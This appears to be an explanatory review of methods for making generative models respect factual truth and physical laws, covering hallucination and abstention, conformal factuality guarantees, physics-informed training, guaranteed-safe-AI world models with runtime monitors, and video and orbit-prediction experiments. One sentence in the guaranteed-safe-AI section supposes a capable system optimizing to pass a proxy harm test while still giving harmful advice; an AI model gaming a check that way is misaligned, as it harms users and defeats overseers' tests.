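# Constraining generative models to truth and physical law: the methods, their limits and what can be guaranteed

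## How generative models produce outputs, and what a guarantee about them would say

A generative model is a computer system that has learned from examples to produce new things of the same kind: text, images, video, molecular structures or simulations of a flowing liquid. It samples from a probability distribution, so the same request can give a different output each time. A constraint is a condition that every output must meet. For example, a summary of a court case must contain no false statements, and a simulated flow in a closed tank must neither create nor destroy liquid. Generative models often produce outputs that look good but break such conditions, and researchers have developed a range of methods to prevent this. The methods differ a good deal in what they can guarantee, partly because some constraints are easier to check than others. Many physical laws are equations that a computer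 can test an output against, but no comparable test exists for truth in general.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, a neural network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge opened in" and the network gives 40% to "1932", 25% to "1936" and the rest to other continuations. Whichever year the draw picks becomes part of the text on which all later tokens depend. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

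P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

During pretraining, the main stage of training, developers adjust the network to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(text) over the training texts. A text that the model gives probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this average, before dividing by the number of texts, and one that it gives probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the texts' frequencies in the training data.

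This stage produces a base model. If a user types "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model may well continue with a date even if his birthday appears nowhere in its training text. Post-training is any training that follows, usually with human examples, preferences or rewards. For instance, people might compare pairs of answers, and the developers then train the model to favour the kind people preferred.

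### From noise to a sample

Images, video and physical fields usually come from a different procedure. To build a diffusion model, the designer fixes a process that gradually turns data into random noise, then trains a network to reverse it (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). Flow matching is closely related, and some researchers count it as a kind of diffusion, but it is easier to write down.

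Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, give the recipe. Take a training example x₁, say a grid of temperatures, and a grid of pure noise x₀ of the same size. Pick a time t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to data, with constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives only the mixture and the time, and has to predict the velocity. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over examples, noise and times:

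average of ‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Many pairs of noise and data can produce the same mixture, so the network cannot recover the velocity of any particular pair. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) points out that the network's best prediction is the average of all the velocities compatible with its input. This average is enough to transform the noise distribution into the data distribution.

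To generate an output, the program draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) writes the simplest version as x ← x + Δt · v(x, t), with Δt = 1/K for K steps. Tutorial code by Lipman and colleagues uses eight steps of a slightly more accurate kind to move 300 random points on a plane into two crescents.

### What the training objective leaves out

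Both procedures aim to produce new examples that, as Lai and colleagues put it, appear to come from the same underlying distribution as the data. Neither the cross-entropy nor the flow-matching loss contains a term for truth or for a law of nature.

Error-free training data does not guarantee true or physically valid outputs, because real models learn from finite data and match its distribution only approximately. A model that perfectly matched a distribution of true texts would write only true things, as Kalai and colleagues grant for a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free data, and the same reasoning applies to physically valid simulations. When the match is imperfect, the loss measures the size of the mismatch, not its kind. Suppose a field has two cells, and two networks' velocity predictions are off by (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). The squared error is 0.02 in both cases,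 but the first error adds material to the field, while the second only moves material from one cell to the other. Likewise, a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to a language model's loss whether it is the date that makes a sentence true or one of two interchangeable adjectives.

These violations occur in practice. *Self-Augmented Diffusion Guidance for Physics-Informed Generation* (2026) treats the training samples as satisfying the governing equation exactly. Samples from a diffusion model trained on them generally do not satisfy it, and the method uses those samples as examples of what to avoid. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) describes models that learn from past chip layouts and draw plausible new ones with features too small to print. It argues that larger models and more data cannot solve the problem, because the objective is wrong. This slightly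 overstates the theoretical case, since a better match to valid layouts would mean fewer invalid ones. The argument is more convincing as a practical point, because qualified manufacturing data is scarce and even a small mismatch can produce invalid layouts.

A model can also obey its constraint but match the data badly. For example, a program that always returns the same picture of still water conserves mass, and a language model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models* (2026) notes that a physical constraint determines which states are admissible, but not which of them occur in the data or how often. Baldan and Guardone (2025) write in *Physics vs Distributions* that obeying the constraint and matching the data often conflict during training. A constrained model therefore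 has to be judged on both.

### Falsehoods, refusals and residuals

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

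An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much abstention matters. The same researchers ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. Its share of correct answers was higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it made more than three times as many errors.

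A model is calibrated if events occur about as often as its probabilities predict. For example, when a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration does not ensure accuracy, since, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that gets every answer wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each has no calibration error. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated but still err on rare facts, for statistical reasons that hold even when every training text is true.

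For physical outputs, the basic quantity is the residual, which measures how far an output is from satisfying an equation and is zero when the equation holds. If a closed tank holds 10 kilograms of water and the generated state contains 10.3 kilograms, the residual for conservation of mass is 0.3 kilograms.

A soft constraint is encouraged by a penalty or reward, such as a squared residual added to the training loss, but outputs may still break it. A hard constraint is built into the system so that every output satisfies it, up to numerical precision. For example, a program can rescale each generated field until its total is exactly 10 kilograms. *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on several equations, each time applying the competing methods to the same pretrained flow-matching model. For the heat equation, the generated solutions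 had to start from a given initial state. The average violation was 5.79 without any enforcement and 5.99 with DiffusionPDE, which applies soft penalties during sampling. It was zero with the paper's own method, which corrects the sample as it forms, and with ECI, an earlier hard-constraint method. The exact margins deserve some caution because the developers were testing their own method against rivals they had to set up themselves. The zeros are more reliable because they follow from how the hard methods work.

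### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that a constraint holds. To be usable, it must specify the constraint, the inputs it covers, the assumptions behind the proof, and whether the constraint always holds or holds with a stated probability. Three claims that a developer might make about a model differ greatly in how well they meet these requirements.

| Claim | Constraint | Inputs covered | Assumptions | Probability |
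|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This field conserves mass to machine precision" | The total equals a known value at every time | This field, or every field from the same sampler | The equation and the known value are right; the correction step converges | Always, up to rounding |
| "At most 10% of answers contain a false claim, on questions like those tested" | Every claim in the answer follows from a chosen reference | New questions of the same kind as the test questions | New and test questions are exchangeable; the people who label the test answers judge them correctly | At least 90%, on average |
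| "This model tells the truth" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The mass claim is the strongest. Anybody can check it for one field by adding up the cells, but extending it to every field the sampler could produce requires an argument about the sampler. Utkarsh and colleagues end with a correction that moves the output to the nearest field satisfying the constraint. This is straightforward when the constraint is linear, and otherwise depends on a numerical solver reaching its answer. The claim also covers only mass. In one of their tests, on Burgers' equation (a simplified model of fluid flow in which sharp shock fronts form), ECI met the initial condition exactly but left an average mass error of 2.05, compared with 0.07 for the same model with no enforcement. A buyer told only that the method "enforces hard physical constraints" would therefore know very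 little about whether it conserves mass.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proves guarantees like the 10% claim. Its method splits an answer into separate claims and deletes the least certain ones, using a set of questions with human-checked answers to decide how many to delete. This works for any language model, however poor, but it requires exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new question might just as well have been one of the checked ones. The guarantee doesn't cover questions from a different field, or from users who have started asking harder things.

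The 90% is also an average over questions. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy and the model answers them without falsehoods 98% of the time, but it answers the hard tenth without falsehoods only 18% of the time. The overall rate is exactly 90%, yet a user who asks only hard questions gets a false claim in 82% of answers. The 90% is an average over the possible choices of checked questions as well. Mohri and Hashimoto tested how much the result depends on that choice and found that the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, on small sets of 50 questions each.

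An empty answer satisfies the constraint "contains no false claim". Correctness here means that the answer follows from a reference, such as a set of Wikipedia pages, so an answer that repeats an error in the reference counts as correct. Other work on factuality guarantees something different. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) bounds the probability that a returned set of answers includes at least one correct one, and a set of nine false answers and one correct one would meet that condition.

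As a guarantee, "This model tells the truth" cannot be right or wrong until someone fills in the empty cells. It then usually becomes something like the 10% claim.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers often report an average error instead of a guarantee, and a low average is easy to mistake for one. If 1,000 generated fields have an average residual of 0.001, each may be off by 0.001, or 999 may be perfect and one off by 1. Since residuals cannot be negative, at most one of the 1,000 fields can have a residual of 1 or more, but the average doesn't identify which one. Only an average of exactly zero shows that every field in the batch has zero residual, and this doesn't extend to other batches unless the sampler is built to force the residual to zero.

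Some averages are even less informative because they do not measure the constraint at all. In another test on Burgers' equation, Utkarsh and colleagues fixed the values at the boundary and compared five methods. A method called D-Flow had the lowest error in the mean solution, 0.0022 against 0.0034 for their own method. But D-Flow's outputs violated the boundary condition by 0.96 on average, while theirs did not violate it. The error in the mean solution compares the average of the generated fields with the average of the true ones, so deviations in opposite directions cancel out.

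### Where a constraint can be applied

The first step is to write a specification, which states the constraint precisely enough for a computer to test. Training can then introduce the constraint in several ways. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between introducing it through the training data, the network's architecture and the loss function. In a language model, the rewards used in post-training have much the same effect as an extra term in the loss. During generation, a program can replace a physical field with the nearest one that satisfies the equation, or block tokens that would break a rule. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, warn that adding such corrections to an already trained physical model makes each sample satisfy the constraint but often lowers quality, because the model was not trained with them. After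 generation, a checker can compare the output with a reference, delete doubtful parts or reject it altogether. The last step is to measure how often the outputs of the finished system, with all of these steps in place, still break the constraint.

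## Writing the constraint as a test a computer can run

Some constraints are almost specifications already, while others lose much of their meaning when written as a test. The table orders six constraints by how closely the available test matches what people want.

| Constraint | Input to the test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass in a simulated field | The value in every cell; the correct total | Where the mass is |
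| Boundary values | The values in the edge cells; the required values | Everything in the interior |
| A full differential equation | The whole field at all times; constants such as viscosity | Detail finer than the grid; physics that the equation leaves out |
| Bond lengths in a molecule | The position of every atom; a list of bonds; a table of normal lengths | Whether the molecule is stable, and whether a chemist could make it |
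| A ball's fall in a video | The ball's position in each frame, as another program estimates it | That program's errors; a ball that changes shape or colour |
| A claim about the world | The claim; a source to compare it with | Errors and gaps in the source |

Utkarsh and colleagues write physical constraints in the form H(u) = 0, where u is the field. For total mass, H(u) = ∫ u dx − C, the total minus the known amount C. For fixed boundary values, H(u) = Au − b, where A picks out the edge cells and b lists the values they must have. Both tests need only simple arithmetic. The mass test assumes no net flow in or out, as with periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other. A correct simulation of a tank with an open tap would fail the test unless the constraint also included the outflow.

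A full conservation law has the form ∂u/∂t + ∇·F(u) = 0, which means that the rate of change at each point plus the net outflow is zero. The flow F depends on physical constants, and whoever writes the specification has to decide how to treat them. Utkarsh and colleagues count a field as physically admissible if it satisfies the law for at least one setting of the constants in a given range. If that range covers both water and oil, a simulation of oil passes even if the oil flows like water. The specification must also include starting and boundary values, because a temperature field that is zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation.

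Bond lengths are easier to compute than a differential equation, but the standard is looser because no law prescribes an exact length. A single bond between two carbon atoms is normally about 1.54 ångströms long (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the tolerance around that figure comes from measured molecules. Some generators output only atom positions, so the testing program has to infer the bonds from the distances. If two carbon atoms that should be bonded are 2.2 ångströms apart, the program may conclude that they are not bonded and skip them in the bond-length test.

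### An equation on a grid

A computer stores a field as a finite list of numbers, so a test has to replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring values. For example, if a cooling drink's temperature above the room, u, starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to u, the exact solution is e⁻ᵗ. A test with time steps of 0.1 estimates the initial rate as (e⁻⁰·¹ − 1)/0.1 = −0.952. The true rate is −1, so the exact solution has a residual of 0.048.

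Conversely, a sequence that loses exactly 10% at every step has zero residual on this grid, yet after ten steps it reaches 0.349, about 5% below the true value of 0.368. A zero residual means that the output satisfies the grid version of the law, and how closely that version matches the law itself depends on the grid. With steps of 0.01, the exact solution's initial residual drops to 0.005, but the output needs ten times as many values.

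A finer grid does not always help. At a shock in Burgers' equation, the value jumps from one cell to the next. A jump of 1 across a cell of width h has an estimated slope of 1/h, which grows as the cells shrink. A test that takes differences can therefore give its largest residuals at the shocks in a correct solution. Comparing totals avoids this, because the amount in a region must change by exactly what crosses its edges, even if the region contains a jump.

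### Finding the ball first

The law of free fall describes the position of a falling ball, but a video consists of pixels. Another program, usually a trained neural network, has to find the ball in every frame before anyone can apply the law, and that program makes mistakes.

A small error in locating an object can make correct motion look physically wrong. Suppose a video of a falling ball has 24 frames per second and shows a metre as 100 pixels. A test can estimate the ball's acceleration from three successive positions as (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)/Δt², which should come to 9.8 metres per second squared. If the program misplaces the ball by one pixel in the middle frame, the estimate shifts by 11.5, so a perfect fall appears to have an acceleration of 21.3, or of −1.7, which is upward. Fitting a curve to many frames averages out random errors but doesn't remove consistent ones.

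The video's scale is also unknown. Without the ball's real size or its distance from the camera, a test can check that the acceleration is constant but not that it is 9.8 m/s². In generated video, the ball may also split in two or fade out halfway down. A tracking program trained on real footage may then follow some other object and return a smooth, plausible path for a ball that no longer exists. Benchmarks for physics in video must handle the same errors.

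### True, supported and believed

A test of a claim such as "The bridge opened in 1932" might check whether the claim is true, supported or believed. It is true if the bridge opened in 1932, and supported if a chosen source gives that year. The model "believes" it, loosely speaking, if something inside the network represents it as true. If a guidebook misprints the year, it supports a false claim, and a model trained on the guidebook may come to believe that claim. A rule against lying would not stop the model from stating the wrong year, because lying means saying what one does not believe.

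Support is the easiest of the three to test because the claim and the source are both text. To test truth directly, a program would need access to the bridge's history, not only what somebody wrote about it. To test belief, it would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls difficult for black-box models.

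Consistency is another substitute for truth. Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, borrow the idea from databases, where programs routinely look for records that break a rule, such as a person with two social security numbers. They propose to hold language models to an ontology, a formal list of concepts and relations with rules such as "every employee is a person". A program can detect answers that contradict the rules, but it misses a wrong number that the model gives every time. Someone also has to translate each sentence into the ontology's terms, and the translation can be wrong.

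### Saying only what the evidence supports

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) turns support into a strict rule for language models. A model is *factual* if everything it outputs is true, and *faithful* if everything it outputs is true according to its evidence. Ordinary training ensures neither. To see why, suppose two worlds agree on every sentence in the training text but disagree on one that isn't in it. The training text is the same in both worlds, so the trained model is too. If it outputs the missing sentence, its output is false in one of the worlds.

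The argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that models are usually wrong. Text contains plenty of indirect evidence about facts it never states, and a person who draws conclusions beyond what they have checked has no guarantee either.

Bouyamourn's remedy is evidential closure: the model may output only sentences that are synonymous with claims in its evidence. Two sentences are synonymous if no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false, so a paraphrase of a true claim is always true. The procedure, called Learn-Babble-Prune, has three stages:

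1. The developer designates a body of evidence, for example an online encyclopaedia, and trains a system to recognize paraphrases of its sentences.
2. The language model writes a candidate answer.
3. A program prints the candidate if it appears in the evidence or paraphrases something there. Otherwise it prints "I don't know."

The output is faithful if the paraphrase recognizer is correct, and factual if the evidence is also correct. When the encyclopaedia gives the wrong year for the bridge, the model may state only that year, and the procedure blocks the right one because it does not paraphrase the evidence. When the encyclopaedia omits the bridge, the answer is "I don't know", even if the model would have got the year right by itself. Bouyamourn accepts this limitation, and expects the need to collect enough evidence to limit such systems more than model size does.

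The rule also blocks ordinary reasoning that combines facts. If the evidence contains "The bridge opened in 1932" and "Its designer died in 1930", the rule blocks the conclusion that the designer never saw the bridge open, because it paraphrases neither sentence. Bouyamourn treats every sentence as stating a single fact and leaves combinations of facts to future work.

The weakest point is the paraphrase recognizer, which is itself a learned system. "Opened in 1932" and "opened in 1923" look similar, and a recognizer that relies on resemblance may accept one as a paraphrase of the other. Bouyamourn argues that language models hallucinate because similarity does not entail synonymy, and the recognizer meant to fix this problem can have it too. The theorems exclude this case by requiring the recognizer to converge on the correct paraphrases. Bouyamourn presents the procedure mainly as a conceptual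 contribution and gives no error rates for it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

All the tests so far examine the output itself, but people often care about what happens when someone acts on it, such as whether a generated control plan makes a tank overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs to these consequences, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically what would follow from a given output, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of failing to meet it.

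The world model and the specification can each be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where the assumptions stay hidden in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. It is often a generative model itself, so a proof that relies on it inherits any violations of physical law. At level 4, someone has formally verified that the world model is a sound simplification of fundamental physics. Specifications have a similar scale. A plain-English rule that another AI system interprets, such as "make no false claims", would be at level 2 of 7.

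A proof of this kind guarantees safety only to the extent that its world model is accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% per step, this bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

The specification can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer can test instead for something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system that optimizes for passing the test may still give harmful advice.

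### Is any world model good enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the lander's software would not cause it to fail. Their proof did not cover the physics of the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. According to an analysis the paper cites, programming and software failures make up about 20% of the risk on Mars missions, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

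Dickson argues that for many of the dangers that worry safety researchers, nobody can build the world model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state is just as hard, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation is even harder to model, because a developer can't know who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it. Dickson also points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. A test that checked each statement for truth would not catch this.

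Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weak, because a human auditor can't use an accurate model hidden inside a powerful AI system.

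A co-author gives a better answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world model has to be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true, but it doesn't have to be complete. For example, a safety proof may need only the fact that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, not the exact temperature. On this view, one could rule out an infection without simulating a whole body, by checking each protein that a virus codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting any sequence that might let the virus enter. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which the co-author accepts for the sake of caution.

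This answers Dickson's demand for complete simulation, but it replaces "harmless" with the narrower condition "cannot enter a human cell". Dickson's examples include a sequence that someone inserts into human DNA with gene-editing tools, and such a sequence doesn't need to enter a cell by itself. Even the narrower test may be infeasible. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes the biology that such proposals require as far beyond the state of the art.

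The co-author also recommends a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. A critic quoted in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likes the idea but goes too far in calling it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee.

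The two sides largely agree about language. The co-author considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, but recommends it for systems like electrical grids and supply chains.

### What has happened since

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed, since mid-2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency changed course that November because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, which made it less worthwhile to pay a team to train specialized ones. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement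 to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

The programme now starts with cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall. A firewall is software, and Dickson already accepted that formal verification works for software. Ammann's main example of success is also software, and is about a decade old. In a US military research programme, verified components such as the core of an operating system withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

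Finding proofs has become much easier. According to the co-author's reply, success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% within a year. Specifications and world models have not improved as much, and they matter more as proofs become easier to find. Ammann writes that trust then depends mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to check. For fields where causes are uncertain, such as climate modelling and epidemiology, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

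Specifying a constraint does not guarantee that a model's output will satisfy it. Passing a test shows only that one output meets the condition as written. For total mass or fixed boundary values, that condition is the constraint itself, provided the required values are right. For a differential equation, it is a version of the law discretized on a grid. The result of testing a falling ball's motion also depends on whether a learned system found the right object. For a factual claim, the result depends on whether a learned system recognized the right paraphrase and whether the source is correct.

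## Training a model to follow physical laws

The most direct way to train a model towards a physical law is to add the law's residual to the training loss. This gives a physics-informed loss:

loss = data error + λ · (residual)²

The developer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the law counts against the data. Suppose a network outputs a single number u, a measurement gives 11 and the law requires 10. The loss is then

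(u − 11)² + λ(u − 10)²

The loss is lowest at u = 10 + 1/(1 + λ), so even a perfectly trained network has a residual of 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.01 for λ = 99. No finite λ brings the residual to zero, because the penalty is almost flat near 10 while the data term still slopes towards 11. Exact projection would return 10. That is probably closer to the truth than 11 if the measurement is noisy, but 11 may be closer if the law leaves out friction.

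A large λ also slows training. Suppose the network has a second output v, which the law does not restrict and for which the data give 5, so the loss gains a term (v − 5)². Gradient descent moves both outputs downhill in steps proportional to the slope. With λ = 1, a step size that brings u to its best value at once also halves the error in v at every step, so less than 1% of that error remains after 7 steps. With λ = 99, the loss curves 50 times more sharply in u, so the step size has to be 50 times smaller. The error in v then shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall below 1% of its initial value. Better optimizers reduce this slowdown, but real networks have millions of parameters and much less convenient loss functions.

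If the measurement is also 10, the conflict disappears and u = 10 is the best output for every λ. Data from an accurate simulator come close to this case. Even then, the optimizer may not find the minimum, and the loss covers only the cases the developer included.

Nonlinear laws pose a further problem for generative models. As explained earlier, a flow-matching network's best prediction from a noisy input is an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose the law is u² = 1, and the data contain 1 and −1 equally often. From pure noise, the best prediction is 0, which breaks the law even though every training example obeys it. Penalizing this violation would push the network away from the prediction it needs to reproduce the data. Linear laws, such as a fixed total mass, don't cause this problem because an average of valid fields is also valid.

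### When the optimizer misses the solution

Researchers have studied the optimization problem most closely in physics-informed neural networks. These networks take a position and a time and return the value of a field there. Developers train them to match the starting and boundary values and to keep the equation's residual small at randomly chosen points in between. Each network solves one equation rather than sampling from a distribution, but its training uses the same kind of penalty.

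In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tried this on some of the simplest equations in physics. One was the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin(x), the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The table gives the networks' average error relative to that solution.

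| Speed β | Ordinary training | Training on slower patterns first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 0.98% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

Ordinary training at β = 40 did barely better than predicting zero everywhere, which would give an error of 100%.

The right-hand column comes from the same network, so the network was large enough to represent the solution. The researchers first trained it with a small β, then raised β in stages, starting each stage from the previous weights. They traced the failures of ordinary training to the penalty, which made the loss so rugged that the optimizer got stuck. Raising λ made the loss more rugged, while lowering it made training easier but produced solutions that broke the equation, and no value they tried solved the problem. They also solved the equation over one short time interval at a time, using the result of each interval as the start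 of the next. On an equation for a substance that spreads and reacts, this cut the error from 93.5% to 2.4% in one of the harder cases.

Later work changed how the penalty enters the optimization, or how precisely the computer evaluates it. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) uses constrained optimization instead of an ordinary penalty and reports improvements of several orders of magnitude on benchmark problems. It also finds that equations with high-order derivatives amplify the noise in an untrained network's predictions, which corrupts the early training steps. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that training fails because it stops too early on a path that would have led to the solution, not because the optimizer gets trapped far from it, and that these networks need the high-precision arithmetic of traditional solvers. FP64,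 the 64-bit number format, keeps about 16 significant digits, compared with about 7 for the 32-bit format.

*FP64 is All You Need* sets out to explain a failure in which the residual is close to zero but the solution is still wrong. For example, if u = 0 at the start, the solution to du/dt = u stays at zero. An output with a constant residual of 0.001 instead follows u = 0.001 · (eᵗ − 1) and reaches 22 by t = 10. Krishnapriyan and colleagues could detect their failures because they knew the exact solutions, but for an equation that nobody has solved, a developer would have only the residual to judge the output by.

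### Inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied generalization by training video models only on videos that obeyed physical laws. A simulator produced videos of a ball moving at constant speed, of two balls colliding without losing energy, and of a ball thrown sideways and falling. The researchers trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters from scratch, on 30,000 to 3 million videos per situation. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program located the balls from their coloured pixels and compared their speeds with the simulator's.

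Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, scaling up the model and the data worked very well. For the ball at constant speed, the average error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most. The latter had almost no room to improve, because the measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos.

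For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same large model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error inside the range. More data did not reliably help. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a still larger model with 456 million parameters did not improve the result either. The follow-up experiments on constant-speed motion used training speeds between 1 and 4, so an error of 0.4 is serious but doesn't mean the balls moved at random.

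These follow-up experiments suggest that the models copy the most similar training videos. In one test, the training videos showed balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When a test ball started at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them, although no force acted on it. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers narrowed the gap between the ranges. In another test, the training videos showed only fast balls, moving in both directions, and a slow test ball sometimes reversed direction mid-video. Models trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

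The model did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, and the researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the generated videos of these 10 combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the training data. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of variety and quantity. However, the share of implausible videos for familiar combinations stayed at 2% or 3% throughout, which supports their explanation.

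Commercial video models are much larger and train on far more varied footage, so fewer requests fall outside their training data. That may make violations of physical law rarer without changing their cause. The survey *World Models* (2026) still describes current video models as learning patterns that correlate with physics, such as objects generally falling downward, without enforcing any law.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

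Kang and colleagues inferred what their models had learned by examining the videos the models generated. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a more thorough test. They fine-tuned a trained model on a small amount of data for a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics from planetary orbits should need only a few examples of gravitational forces to predict the others.

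Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On new sequences, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, training it on 1% of the true force values. Its predictions of the other 99% were poor.

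To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers repeated the exercise on 10,000 solar systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not contain the distance. When they ran the same search on a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in every sample.

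Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute distances or the forces that depend on them. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors.

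What the network then learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a linear formula could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With 2 positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse's dimensions. The network using 100 positions had learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the one using 2 had learned something like Newton's forces.

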